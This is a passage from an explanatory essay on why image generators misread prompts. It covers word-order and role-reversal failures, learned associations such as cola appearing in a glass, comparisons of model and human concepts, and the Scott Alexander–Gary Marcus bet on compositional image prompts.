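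Marcus had no access to Imagen and relied on examples others had published. The rewording also adds information, because "on the shoulders" specifies where the horse goes, though a person would not need that hint.

In *Form, function, and the giant gulf*, Marcus extends the argument to the parts of objects. He distinguishes between a picture's quality, its match with the words, and an understanding of the things in it. A generator trained on many photos of bicycles can put wheel shapes in the usual places without representing them as the parts that roll. An ordinary picture of a bicycle will look the same either way, so Marcus tested Stable Diffusion with requests about the parts. It had trouble labeling the parts of a bicycle that roll on the ground and drawing a white bicycle with green wheels. In *DALL-E is really lousy at body parts and object-parts*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis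 (2022) tried DALL-E 2 with prompts such as a rabbit with four ears and a table with a glass top and wooden legs.

In November 2024, Marcus and Davis ran 17 such tests with ChatGPT and DALL-E 3. They allowed three attempts at each and explained each error to the system. Four tests succeeded, two on the first attempt. In one failure, ChatGPT's text described a rabbit with four ears, but the picture below it showed a rabbit with two. Marcus and Davis called the relation between language and images "superficial and unpredictable", but warned that it is dangerous to describe a machine's errors in terms meant for human errors, especially from a few examples. One of the failed tests, a violin without a bridge, succeeded in Davis's *Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications* (2025).

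The tests support the claim that a convincing picture of a bicycle is poor evidence that a model knows about bicycles. They are less informative about what the model lacks, because each prompt tests several abilities at once. The violin prompt involves negation, the green wheels require attribute binding (giving each property to the right object), and the labels require legible text in the right place. A rabbit with four ears also conflicts with nearly every rabbit in the training images.

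### How much depends on the encoder

One objection to this view is that the early failures came from one weak component. Yuksekgonul and colleagues themselves suspected CLIP, and they speculated that Imagen did better on tests of compositionality because its encoder, T5, was a language model. Their explanation of how an encoder learns to neglect word order applies only to contrastive training, so it does not cover generators whose encoders were trained in other ways.

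The failures continued in models that did not use CLIP. Imagen used T5 and still could not put the horse on the astronaut when asked plainly. In *Evaluating Compositional Scene Understanding in Multimodal Generative Models*, Fu, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave DALL-E 3 the 75 prompts from Conwell and Ullman's experiment, a third of them slightly reworded, and found better results than DALL-E 2's for every relation. For "in", "on" and "near", average agreement with the prompt was above 80%, compared with less than 40% for DALL-E 2. They then reversed the roles in 30 prompts, so that "a tiger chasing a rabbit" became "a rabbit chasing a tiger", and agreement fell significantly. It fell most for "on", "in" and "chasing", and hardly changed for "near" and "touching", where the reversal does not affect the meaning. Most combinations of two relations in one prompt also scored low.

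In *Role Bias in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Malakouti and Kovashka (2025) attribute role reversals to the pull of more common scenes rather than to a poor encoder. They tested ten actions on several generators, including DALL-E 3 and three versions of Stable Diffusion. When prompted for a mouse chasing a cat, the generators tended to produce a cat chasing a mouse. Yet they correctly produced a mouse chasing a boy, which is also a rare scene. The generators could therefore depict a mouse as the chaser, but failed when swapping the roles in the prompt would give a far more common scene.

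This moves the shortcut from the encoder to the network that makes the image. Suppose 1,000 training captions mention a cat, a mouse and a chase, and the cat is the chaser in 999 of them. Even if the encoder preserved word order perfectly, an image network that ignored it and always drew the cat as the chaser would be wrong about only one caption, which would barely affect its training score.

The statistical evidence is mixed. Conwell and colleagues found that prompts made of phrases more common in books tended to get better pictures, with a rank correlation of 0.43 across 35 prompts. Fu and colleagues used a language model to estimate how likely each prompt was and found a correlation of only 0.09, though they compared individual images, which vary more than averages for whole prompts. If Malakouti and Kovashka are right, both studies should have measured how much more common the reverse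 of a scene is than the scene itself, not how rare the scene is.

Marcus's most ambitious claim does depend on how the systems work inside. In 2022 he argued that image generators treat prompts as strings of words, without working out their grammatical structure, and that expecting them to be fully sensitive to syntax was wishful thinking. But CLIP improved at assigning roles after training on better examples, and DALL-E 3 improved on every relation that Fu and colleagues tested, without anyone building in the syntactic trees he had in mind. Conwell and colleagues ask whether such systems lack an ability or have one that other pressures override. The example of the mouse and the boy suggests that the ability is present but overridden, at least for assigning roles.

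Pairs of prompts that arrange the same words differently, such as "an astronaut riding a horse" and "a horse riding an astronaut", can test what remains of the view. If the success rates for the two prompts added up to well over 100%, the generator could not be treating that pair as a pure bag of words. If it still did much better on the familiar arrangement than on the reverse, the familiar arrangement would still be overriding some of what the user wrote. A generator would have overcome both problems if its rates added up to well over 100% and it did equally well on both prompts.

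## The view that models learn associations in place of concepts

Grammar cannot explain every misread prompt. "A tea cup of iced coke" doesn't describe one thing acting on another, so there are no roles to reverse, yet the leading image generators of 2023 put the cola in a glass, which the prompt never mentions. One explanation is that the models have learned which things appear together in pictures, so they treat the glass as part of what "iced coke" means.

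### What a concept does

A *concept* is what lets someone recognise a kind of thing, draw inferences about it and combine it with others. A person with the concept of a cup can recognise cups of unfamiliar shapes, infer that a cracked one will leak, and imagine one made of chocolate.

Psychologists and philosophers disagree about what a concept consists of. The oldest answer is a definition, such as "a small open vessel for drinking". Definitions work well for squares and haikus, but few everyday words have one that covers every case. Prototype theories propose a set of typical features, which explains why a china cup with a handle seems a better example than a paper cup without one. Exemplar theories propose memories of particular cups. Theory-based accounts add knowledge of causes, such as that a cup has walls to keep the tea in. These accounts can be compatible. *Alignment Games* (Subramonyam,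 Agrawala and Follmer, 2026) lists prototypes, remembered examples and causal knowledge among the things people use to interpret a word.

Whether an image generator has concepts depends partly on which theory of concepts is used. A model that has learned what cups typically look like meets most of the requirements of a prototype theory. It may still lack the causal knowledge that some other theories require, and its training does little to reward that knowledge directly. A diffusion model learns to predict the noise added to captioned images, and anything that usually appears with the captioned object helps it do so.

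Suppose all the training photos of cola show a container and 90% show a glass. A person understands that cola needs a container but that the glass is only customary. In the photos, the two patterns differ only in frequency. Other photos show tea, milk and soup in many kinds of vessel, so a model could learn from them that containers are interchangeable. Ordinary prompts cannot show whether it has, because a request for cola in a glass will succeed either way.

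### The glass that nobody asked for

In *Lost in Translation*, Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2024) looked for prompts that break the usual pairings. They named the problem *latent concept misalignment*. It occurs when a prompt mentions two things and an unmentioned third thing displaces one of them.

The researchers began with 50 pairs of things that image generators drew wrongly, found by examining collections of image captions and user prompts. They then used GPT-3.5, a language model, to generate more pairs of the same kinds, such as a drink in an unusual container or an animal in front of the wrong landmark. This produced 499 pairs that the generators could not draw from a prompt that only named the two things. GPT-3.5 wrote five fuller prompts for each pair, the generators made four images per prompt, and people checked all 9,980 images. For 272 pairs (55%), none of the 20 images was right.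 The researchers attributed 173 of these failures to a third thing that the prompts did not mention.

The researchers had looked for difficult pairs, so the 55% doesn't measure how often ordinary prompts fail. The other 45% is more informative because those pairs had failed as bare lists, but fuller sentences and repeated attempts produced at least one correct image.

Zhao and colleagues then gave SDXL, a version of Stable Diffusion, only the item it tended to leave out, such as the tea cup, for the early denoising steps, and the whole prompt after that. A program scored how well the image matched each item and switched to the whole prompt earlier or later if one item dominated the other. With this schedule, more than half of the 173 pairs produced at least one correct image in 20. DALL-E 3, which had more detailed training captions, did about as well without the schedule.

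Luck could explain part of the gain. The researchers took the baseline of zero from the same images they had used to select the pairs. A pair with a true success rate of 5% has a 36% chance of failing 20 times in a row, and then a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in the next 20 attempts. But two other systems, Attend-and-Excite and Anole, brought little improvement on the same pairs, so luck probably explains only a small part of the gain.

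The success of the schedule counts against the strongest version of this view, because SDXL could not have added cola to a tea cup that was already taking shape if it had learned the drink and the glass as inseparable. But the association determined the output when the prompt named both the cola and the tea cup from the start. In July 2024, the current versions of Midjourney, DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion 3 still did poorly on the plain phrase, although an elaborate prompt written by GPT-4 sometimes helped DALL-E 3.

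The café owner's sugar cubes may have a similar origin. The word "sugar" in the prompt could have produced them, but many photographs of tea also include sugar bowls. To separate the two explanations, someone could ask the same generator for "a cup of tea" and count how many images contain sugar. If sugar appeared as often as it did with "no sugar", the association with tea would be enough to explain it. If it appeared less often, mentioning sugar had made it more likely to appear.

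### Prompts that contradict an association

Many odd combinations cause no trouble, and *Image Generation from Contextually Contradictory Prompts* (Huberman, Patashnik and colleagues, 2025) offers an account of which ones do. Under its definition, A *contextually contradicts* B if the model associates A with a third thing, C, that is incompatible with B. For example, the paper's base model associates butterflies with flowers, which do not belong inside a beehive. A request for a butterfly in a bee's hive therefore often produces a butterfly on a flower, although a reader would see no contradiction in the request.

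The attention weights between words and parts of the image show where such conflicts arise. For the prompt "a howling wolf", "howling" affected the wolf's mouth and also a moon that the prompt did not mention. For "a woman writing with a dart", "writing" and "dart" both affected the area around the hand. "Writing" had more weight there, and the woman held a pen.

The order in which an image forms makes the problem worse. Early denoising steps settle the layout and the broad areas of colour, and later steps add detail but cannot undo the layout. Given "a howling wolf and a flying bat at midday", the model produced a night scene with a moon in the first few steps, too early for "midday" to have any effect afterwards. Huberman and colleagues instead started with a prompt for a dog and a bird at midday and switched to the real prompt partway through. The scene stayed bright while the dog became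 a wolf and the bird became a bat. Starting with a rat instead of the bird failed because rats don't fly, so the layout had nothing in the air and the model produced a sitting wolf with bat wings.

In the full method, GPT-4o looks for conflicts in the prompt, writes up to three substitute prompts and chooses the steps at which each applies. The image model needs no retraining. The researchers tested the method with FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3 (SD3) on three sets of prompts. GPT-4o graded each image from 1 to 5, and the researchers multiplied the grades by 20, so the lowest possible score is 20.

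| Prompts | FLUX alone | FLUX with substitutes | SD3 alone | SD3 with substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 scenes that defy common sense | 78.9 | 85.1 | 82.6 | 85.9 |
| The 100 hardest of those for current models | 44.3 | 62.1 | 55.7 | 64.4 |
| 40 contextual contradictions | 57.2 | 66.2 | 57.5 | 65.3 |

On the hardest prompts, the new method raised FLUX's score from 2.2 to 3.1 on the original five-point scale, a clear gain but still a mediocre result. When 61 people compared pairs of images, they judged the new method's image closer to the prompt 81% of the time against FLUX and 70% against SD3. On simple prompts without contradictions, FLUX scored about 93 with or without the method.

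Badly chosen substitutes caused 63% of the method's failures. Another third came from things the image model could not draw even with a suitable schedule, such as a man jumping into an empty swimming pool. The association between pools and water may be so strong that the model has no usable representation of a pool without water.

GPT-4o also supplied the reasoning that a bird can replace a bat because both fly. The successes therefore show that FLUX can draw many of these scenes, but not that it can infer what they require.

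Rare requests can also cause errors, even when they contain no contradiction. *ADAPT* (Lee, Oh and colleagues, 2026) addresses requests such as a banana-shaped car. It improves on an earlier method, R2F, which alternates between a rare request, such as "a hairy frog", and a more common relative, such as "a hairy animal". R2F uses GPT-4o to estimate when to drop the common version, whereas ADAPT uses the attention weights. On a test of rare combinations graded by GPT-4o, SD3 scored 61.5 alone, 75.7 with R2F and 83.1 with ADAPT. The gain was largest for single objects with an unusual property, where ADAPT raised the score from 49.4 to 96.3.

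R2F's results suggest that rarity and contradiction are partly separate problems. R2F raised SD3's score on rare combinations by 14 points. In Huberman and colleagues' tests, however, it added only about one point on the hardest scenes, while their own method added nearly nine.

Developers cannot solve these problems by removing the associations, because they also fill in what users leave out. A prompt for a duck almost always produces water, and a prompt for a polar bear produces snow, which is probably what most people want when they don't mention a background. The café owner got tea without milk in the same way. An ideal generator would treat the association as a default and drop it when the prompt called for something else. FLUX did not manage this even for style. It often drew implausible scenes, such as a kangaroo delivering mail on a bicycle, as cartoons, sometimes even when the prompt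 asked for a photorealistic image.

### Words the model does not recognise

A generator returns a picture even if it has learned nothing about the words in the prompt. Simonen, Kiviniemi and Oppenlaender (2025), in *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation*, studied what Midjourney 6.1 draws in such cases. Their prompts included invented names, misspelled words, web addresses, abbreviations and Finnish words such as *hevonen* (horse). Two of the researchers sorted the 440 resulting images by eye and found ten pictures that recurred across unrelated prompts, which they called *default images*. They labelled one "Lady-Birdhead". Portraits of women and birds were common themes.

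The images repeated partly because every run used the same starting noise. Pictures made from other starting noise shared only some of the themes. Default images also disappeared when the unknown word was part of a longer prompt, because the familiar words then determined the picture and the unknown one often had no visible effect.

In a small survey, 30 people rated how satisfied they were with four images, given the prompts, on a scale from 1 to 7. For two of the images, the researchers had secretly replaced part of the prompt with the nonsense word "greagoft". The average rating was 5.2 when the word replaced a raven on a woman's head, a subtle change, and 2.7 when it replaced leaves and flowers, where the mismatch was more obvious. A default image scored 2.6. An image that matched its prompt exactly scored 4.5, lower than the image with the replaced raven. The survey used only one image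 of each kind, so the ratings may reflect how attractive the pictures were as much as how well they matched their prompts.

Default images are weak evidence that models lack concepts. Midjourney can draw horses but doesn't connect them with *hevonen*, the Finnish word for horse, and neither does a person who speaks no Finnish. A person would ask what the word means, whereas Midjourney returns a finished picture with no warning that it did not recognise the word.

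### Comparing model and human concepts

Wrong pictures are only indirect evidence about a model's concepts, since a model might represent something well and draw it badly. Psychologists use a test that requires no drawing, in which people see three images and pick the odd one out. Researchers can give a vision model the same test by finding the two images with the most similar embeddings and counting the third as its answer.

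*Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2025) compared several vision models with people in this way and scored each model by how often it chose the most popular human answer. Guessing would score 33%.

| What the three images show | Original models | Agreement among people | After training on human-like judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
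| Things from broadly different categories | 36–57% | 62% | 66–69% |
| Things within one category | 46–63% | 66% | 59–63% |
| Two things from one category and one from another | 82–94% for classifiers and models trained like CLIP | 89% | Up to 93% |

The original models were good at category boundaries and worse at broad relations. One of them placed lizards close to some plants and fruits because of similar textures, colours or backgrounds. The association view would predict this of a system that groups things by how they look and where they appear. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro did about as well as the better vision models or slightly better, so language training had not removed the difference.

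Yet the best original model came within five percentage points of human agreement on the broad comparisons, while the worst was barely better than guessing. The method Muttenthaler and colleagues used to improve the models also suggests that models and people differ partly in what they emphasize. They first adjusted one model's embeddings to fit human answers, using a transformation that can only reweight, combine and shift the numbers already there. The adjusted model reached 62% on a separate test where disagreement among people limited the possible score to 67%, so much of the information about broad categories must already have been in the embeddings. They then used the adjusted model to label many more images and trained the other models on those labels. In 32 of 40 tests, this also made the models better at learning a category from a single example.

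These models recognise images and do not generate them, so the results apply to generators only if similar training has similar effects. There is also evidence that models resemble people in some ways. *Universal dimensions of visual representation* (Chen and Bonner, 2025) found that networks with very different designs and training learn some of the same visual dimensions, and that these shared dimensions best match activity in the human brain. Fewer than ten of them account for most of a network's measured similarity to the brain. A network could easily match the brain on so few dimensions and still differ from people in how it recognises lizards.

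Researchers can make a different comparison with text models by asking for a definition and then testing whether the model can apply it. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) begin by explaining that exams work for people because human misunderstandings follow patterns. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions can reveal the mistake.

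To state this formally, let an interpretation *f* label every possible example of a concept as valid (1) or invalid (0). Let *f*\* be the correct interpretation and 𝓕<sub>h</sub> the set of all interpretations that people might hold. A *keystone* is a smallest set of questions *S* for which

$$f \in \mathcal{F}_h \;\text{ and }\; f(x) = f^*(x) \text{ for all } x \in S \quad\Longrightarrow\quad f = f^*$$

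A person who answers every question in *S* correctly must have understood the concept. This does not hold for a model that can misunderstand the concept in ways no person would, since it can answer every question correctly and still have the concept wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues call this *potemkin understanding*, after the fake villages.

They asked seven models about 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. After a correct definition, they still failed 40% of the tasks that required them to produce an example, and 40% of those that required them to edit one. When they had to judge whether an example was valid, they were wrong about 27.5% of the time. (The paper reports this as 0.55, on a scale where guessing scores 1.)

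No people took these tests, so the claim that human errors would look different rests on argument and examples. Many people can define a Shakespearean sonnet and still write a faulty one. The conclusion also depends on Mancoridis and colleagues' treatment of a concept as a set of rules, which makes a correct definition strong evidence of understanding. On a prototype or causal account of concepts, it would be much weaker evidence. The models tested, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are also old now.

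*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) interprets the same results differently. A model may be able to explain a rhyme scheme, find errors in it and write in it, but these abilities may be poorly connected, whereas in people they tend to go together. Researchers cannot tell from behaviour alone whether the mechanism for a task is absent, unused, misapplied or overridden. Any of these four could also explain a picture of cola in a glass. The experiments that changed the prompt partway through generation rule out complete absence for many prompts, because the right image appeared when the conflicting word was added later.

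Learning from associations can also give a model more than the word "association" suggests. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), models trained only on text represent colour words in a pattern that matches human colour perception. On the other hand, some models that can name a celebrity's parent cannot name the celebrity when given the parent. The contrast between "association" and "concept" may therefore be a difference in how far a model extends what it has learned. One could test this by training a generator on photos of cola in tea cups and then asking for lemonade in a soup bowl. If the lemonade images improved as well as the cola images, the model would have learned something about drinks and containers, rather than just one more association.

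### Concepts that change with the situation

People agreed with one another only 62% of the time on the broad odd-one-out questions, and one person's answer can change with the setting. This complicates comparisons between a model's concepts and human ones, which assume that people share a stable set of concepts.

Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2026), in *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment*, studied judgements that people made with a further image in view. One set of three contained a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart. With a picture of a deer as the context, people chose the canoe as the odd one out. A model without access to the context chose the dog, because the canoe and the cart are both vehicles. The researchers let the context change the similarity between images *i* and *j*:

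$$s_{ij \mid c} = \tilde{x}_i^{\top} A_c\, \tilde{x}_j$$

Here *x̃<sub>i</sub>* and *x̃<sub>j</sub>* are the adjusted embeddings of the two images, and *A<sub>c</sub>* is a grid of weights that a small network calculates from the context image *c*. Suppose each embedding has two numbers, for "animal" and "vehicle": (1, 0) for the dog, (0, 1) for the canoe and (0.6, 0.8) for the cart. If both weights are 1, the cart's similarity is 0.6 to the dog and 0.8 to the canoe, so the dog is the odd one out. If using the deer as context doubles the weight on "animal" and halves the weight on "vehicle", the similarities become 1.2 and 0.4, so the canoe is the odd one out. In the experiments, using the context improved the models' accuracy by up to 15%.

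*Alignment Games* applies a similar idea to requests. Someone asks for a poster to be "more visually appealing for a five-year-old", imagining bold shapes and less text, but the model adds bright colours and cartoons. Both results fit the words, and a human designer might have made the same choice as the model. Subramonyam and colleagues explain that people interpret a task based on the situation, their goals and their past experience. They may differ over which features matter, what those features should be, or which should take priority. Their interpretations can differ as long as the differences do not affect the task.

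On this account, a mismatch between a model and its user does not by itself show that the model lacks a concept. But *Alignment Games* proposes a framework and reports no experiment. Its examples reinterpret problems that users of other systems had reported, and it does not show that differing concepts caused them. The account also fits "appealing" better than "tea cup", because people disagree about what appeals to a child, but few would accept a tall soda glass as a tea cup. One way to separate the two cases is to show the image to several people who know only the prompt. If nearly all of them reject it, the model has misread the word, and if they are divided, the user's interpretation was one of several.

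A mistake about someone's concepts can also lead to a mistake about what they want. Suppose the café owner thinks of a "cup" as standing alone and rejects every picture in which it has a saucer. If all those saucers were white, a system without the owner's concept might conclude that the owner dislikes white china. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) shows that when systems infer people's values from their actions, ignoring the concepts those people use can lead to systematic errors. It also reports an experiment in which people took an agent's concepts into account when interpreting its behaviour. *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) argues more generally that people and AI systems need shared concepts before they can share values.

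## The view that better language models will close the gap

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws* reported in April 2026 that OpenAI was retiring DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3, the two generators behind many of the best-known misread prompts. DALL-E 2 drew golden fish because the prompt also mentioned a gold ingot, and DALL-E 3 often drew a potato when asked for something that was not a potato.

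The most hopeful view of the gap is that such mistakes are temporary, because they result from training captions with little detail, small text encoders and generators that understood language poorly. Developers can improve all of this without inventing a new kind of system. Someone who holds this view can accept nearly every experiment on the older generators, including the findings that CLIP's training gave it little reason to learn word order and that the iced coke appeared in a glass. The dispute is over whether larger and better-trained versions of the same technology will keep making the same mistakes.

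### What each advance should fix

In May 2022, Google used the language model T5 as the text encoder for Imagen. T5 had learned by restoring missing stretches of ordinary text, a task that a model does less well if it ignores word order. For example, to fill the gap in "the astronaut fell off the ___", it helps to know who was riding what. Google's researchers reported that enlarging the text encoder improved the match between image and prompt more than enlarging the image network did.

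An encoder like this should reduce errors that start with a jumbled embedding. But the image network still has to use what the encoder preserves, and Imagen kept putting the astronaut on the horse. Surge AI, a company that pays people to evaluate AI output, had 20 of its workers compare Imagen with DALL-E 2 on five hard prompts. They preferred Imagen on three and DALL-E 2 on two, so the larger encoder helped only modestly, at best, with scenes that difficult.

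For DALL-E 3, in 2023, OpenAI changed the training captions. It trained a program to describe images in detail, ran it on the training images, and trained the generator on 95% machine-written captions and 5% original ones. Suppose the web caption for a photo of a cat chasing a mouse is "Tuesday chaos". Those words don't help the network predict the noise. If the caption is "a grey cat on the left chases a brown mouse past a blue bowl", a network that assigns grey to the cat and blue to the bowl will predict the noise better than one that mixes them up. Detailed captions should therefore reduce errors of attribute binding and position. They should help little with negation, because a description of a photo rarely mentions what is missing from it. This may be why DALL-E 3 did much better with "in" and "on" than with "not".

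Some developers of open models have since replaced T5 with much larger language models. FLUX.2, which the German company Black Forest Labs released in November 2025, uses a 24-billion-parameter model from Mistral that processes both text and images. This kind of encoder should help most with unfamiliar wording, like the Finnish word for horse that Midjourney could not connect with horses, and with indirect descriptions like "the animal on the Ferrari badge".

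In March 2025 OpenAI built image generation into GPT-4o, the model that already handled the conversation. The company said the new generator was autoregressive, meaning that it builds an image piece by piece, unlike DALL-E, which uses diffusion. Using one model for both jobs should remove errors that occur when a chat model passes a request to a separate image model, as when ChatGPT described a rabbit with four ears above a picture of a rabbit with two. OpenAI said that GPT-4o could handle 10 to 20 objects in a scene, while other systems struggled with five to eight.

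OpenAI promised more for its next model, GPT Image 1.5. *The new ChatGPT Images is here* (2025) told users they would get "the output you're picturing", which is a claim about intent fidelity as well as prompt fidelity.

ChatGPT Images 2.0 followed in April 2026 with an option OpenAI calls thinking mode, which lets the system reason and search the web before drawing. According to Engadget's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 is better at rendering non-Latin text*, the system can also check its outputs. Searching should prevent factual errors, such as the wrong façade on a building finished after the model's training. Reasoning could catch conflicts like the howling wolf at midday before the system adds a moon to the layout.

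How much checking helps depends on how good the checker is. Suppose a generator gets a scene right 60% of the time, and a checker passes every good image and catches 90% of the bad ones. Redrawing each rejected image once would raise the success rate to 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.6, or about 82%. If the checker caught only 30% of the bad images, the rate would be about 67%.

Outsiders can't easily tell how much the thinking mode contributes in practice. The Decoder's *OpenAI's ChatGPT Images 2.0 thinks before it generates* tested the thinking and instant modes on a complicated scene that begins with a monkey holding a pink banana and sitting on a tiger. Both modes handled it well, so the extra reasoning wasn't needed for that prompt.

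OpenAI's two releases since then have concentrated on speed and revision. OpenAI says Images 2.5, from September 2026, drifts less as instructions become more specific and is better at changing only what the user asks it to change. Users can also place comments on parts of a picture. In early testing, Axios' *Hands on with ChatGPT's new image editor* (2026) found that Images 2.5 preserved the likeness of people and pets much better than its predecessor. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), from November 4, advertises even faster generation and more precise edits, and reports usage of 4 billion images a week.

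Google has taken a similar approach with its Nano Banana models, part of the multimodal Gemini family. Neowin's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Images 2.0 to rival Google's Nano Banana 2* identifies the version Google announced early in 2026 as Gemini 3.1 Flash Image. When Images 2.0 came out, Google's model ranked second to it on Image Arena, a public ranking based on which of two images people prefer.

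### Alexander's bet

In June 2022 Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, showed how DALL-E 2 handled a request for a red sphere on a blue cube, with a yellow pyramid to the right and a green table underneath. Most of the shapes and colours appeared, but in the wrong arrangement. Alexander guessed that "a slightly better language model" would solve most such problems, and expected them to go away within a few months of research. A reader called Vitor, who made a $100 bet with Alexander over the disagreement, replied that the failure showed DALL-E 2 lacked an internal model of the world, and that truly solving it would be as hard as building human-level AI.

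Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* sets out the terms. On June 1, 2025, the best image generator available would get ten attempts at each of five scenes:

- in stained glass, a woman in a library, with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth
- in oils, a man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat
- as digital art, a child crossing a desert on a llama that has a bell on its tail
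- as a 3D render, an astronaut in space holding a fox that is wearing lipstick
- in pixel art, a farmer in a cathedral with a red basketball in hand

Alexander would win if, for at least three of the scenes, at least one of the ten images was right in every detail. Robots could stand in for people, because some generators at the time would not generate images of humans. If the two disagreed, the pseudonymous writer Gwern would decide.

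Requiring every detail to be correct is strict, but the bet is generous in allowing ten attempts at each scene. A generator that drew each scene correctly in one image out of 15 would have about an even chance of getting any given scene right at least once in ten attempts, and so about an even chance of winning the bet.

| Generator and judge | Cat | Farmer | Llama | Fox | Raven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
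| DALL-E 2, June 2022 (Alexander) | No | No | No | No | No |
| Imagen, September 2022 (Alexander) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| The same Imagen pictures (Surge AI) | Yes | No | Judges split | No | No |
| DALL-E 3, January 2024 (Surge AI) | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Imagen 3, December 2024 (Alexander) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| GPT-4o, June 2025 (Gwern) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Alexander first claimed to have won the bet after three months, in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. Imagen would not draw humans, so robots replaced all the people, and Alexander accepted one as a farmer partly because it wore a little hat. Readers objected, and Surge AI showed the pictures to ten of its workers. Nine accepted the best cat picture. They split five to five on the llama, and some thought its bell looked like a globe on its rear. None thought the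 robot with the basketball looked like a farmer. Surge AI also asked people who had not seen the prompts to guess them from the pictures, and nobody in the published sample mentioned lipstick on the fox. Alexander withdrew the claim and agreed to wait.

For the January 2024 test, Surge AI had five workers rate ten images of each scene. DALL-E 3 got the cat right in nine images but the farmer in only two, usually failing because the basketball looked orange. The bell was never near the llama's tail. All 50 of Midjourney's images failed. Training on detailed captions had brought DALL-E 3 within one scene of winning, but it still could not put a key in a raven's mouth.

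By late 2024, Google's Imagen 3 had met or exceeded the bet's threshold. *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, credited it with four of the five scenes, using only four images per scene. Alexander later counted three in a related set of pictures, but he had not been able to reach Surge AI for a ruling and let the bet continue.

On June 1, 2025, GPT-4o drew all five scenes correctly on the first attempt. Gwern ruled that Alexander had won, accepting the basketball as red because the whole picture had a yellow tint.

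Five first-time successes are far more than the bet required. A generator with an even chance of winning the bet would get all five about once in 760,000 tries. But a fairly unreliable generator could still do it, since one that succeeded 55% of the time would get five in a row about once in 20 tries.

Alexander was right that models would improve, but the improvement took nearly three years rather than a "few months", and GPT-4o was much more than a slightly better language model. GPT-4o also differed from DALL-E 3 in several ways, and OpenAI published too little about either model for outsiders to work out how much of the improvement came from better language ability.

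### Whether solved prompts mean a solved problem

In *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus agreed that Alexander had won the bet but denied that AI had mastered compositionality in images. He argued that the five prompts had been public for three years, so a company could have trained its model on them or on purpose-made variants, and that success with a handful of prompts does not establish a general ability. Marcus asked GPT-4o for five characters on a stage, from left to right: a man missing an arm, a dog with an extra leg, a three-headed bear, a child with a donkey in its arms, and a doctor holding a bicycle without wheels. Four attempts failed. In the first, the man had both arms, the bear had two heads and the bicycle had one wheel.

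The worry about training data doesn't explain much here, though it is reasonable in general. Marcus also reported that GPT-4o correctly drew a scientist in a nightclub holding a blue frisbee with a red basketball on top, a scene that was not in the bet. The stage prompt was also new, but it was far harder than any of Alexander's five, so the failure on it could be due to novelty or difficulty. A fairer test would keep the difficulty the same and change the content, for instance by asking for a camel with a ribbon on its ear. Davis, who has often run such tests with Marcus, found GPT-4o "very substantially improved" when he repeated some of their older ones in July 2025.

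Alexander had found the limit independently. GPT-4o could not quite draw a fox wearing lipstick, holding a basketball under its arm and reading a newspaper with a given headline, with a raven on its shoulder holding a key in its mouth. Alexander compared this to a person trying to remember a long request after hearing it once. On this account, the model can interpret each part of the prompt but fails to keep track of them all together, and the solution is to let it draw part of the picture, check the prompt and continue. OpenAI released its thinking mode less than a year later. However, Marcus's test points to a weakness in that solution, because GPT-4o also misdescribed the errors in its own pictures. If the model doesn't detect an error such as a second arm, it won't correct it.

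Alexander bases his broader argument on how text models have improved. In January 2020, Marcus published a list of prompts that OpenAI's GPT-2 had failed. For example, GPT-2 continued a sentence about growing up on Mykonos by saying that the speaker was fluent in Creole. For Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet*, from 2022, Alexander gave nine of these prompts to a newer version of GPT-3, which got between five and seven right, depending on how strictly the answers were marked. Of six later prompts that the original GPT-3 had failed, the newer version got four right and a fifth half right. Alexander also tried a similar example each time, so that he would not mistake a hand-made fix to a published prompt for progress. He therefore predicted that a bigger but otherwise similar successor to DALL-E 2 would solve the problems on the current list, and that critics would then draw up a new one.

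He did not think this proved Marcus wrong, since a system can get steadily better at every listed task and still lack something that people have. In a reply quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, Marcus granted that the chance of a correct answer to any given example had gone up, but saw no reason to think that the underlying problem had gone away.

Alexander and Marcus can each cite evidence that the other's position already allows for. If a generator improved from 20% success to 99%, nearly every old failure would disappear, as Alexander expects. But if it made 4 billion images a week, the remaining 1% would be 40 million bad images, and Marcus could still find new examples. To settle this, researchers would need to know how often a generator fails on prompts that nobody chose for their difficulty, and whether the failures are scattered or follow a pattern.

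Marcus found half a dozen failures by GPT-4o in less than an hour, and predicted that such examples would still be easy to find at the end of 2027. Images 2.0 has since succeeded at one of his oldest examples. In April 2026 the programmer Simon Willison (2026) posted a picture it made of a horse riding an astronaut, who is riding a pelican, which is riding a bicycle.

### Predictions, and the wishes that remain

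If weak language ability is the main cause of misread prompts, each new generation of models should follow prompts more closely, including new prompts as well as famous ones. Generators should also become as good at depicting "a mouse chasing a cat" as "a cat chasing a mouse". Over time, only longer and longer requests should fail.

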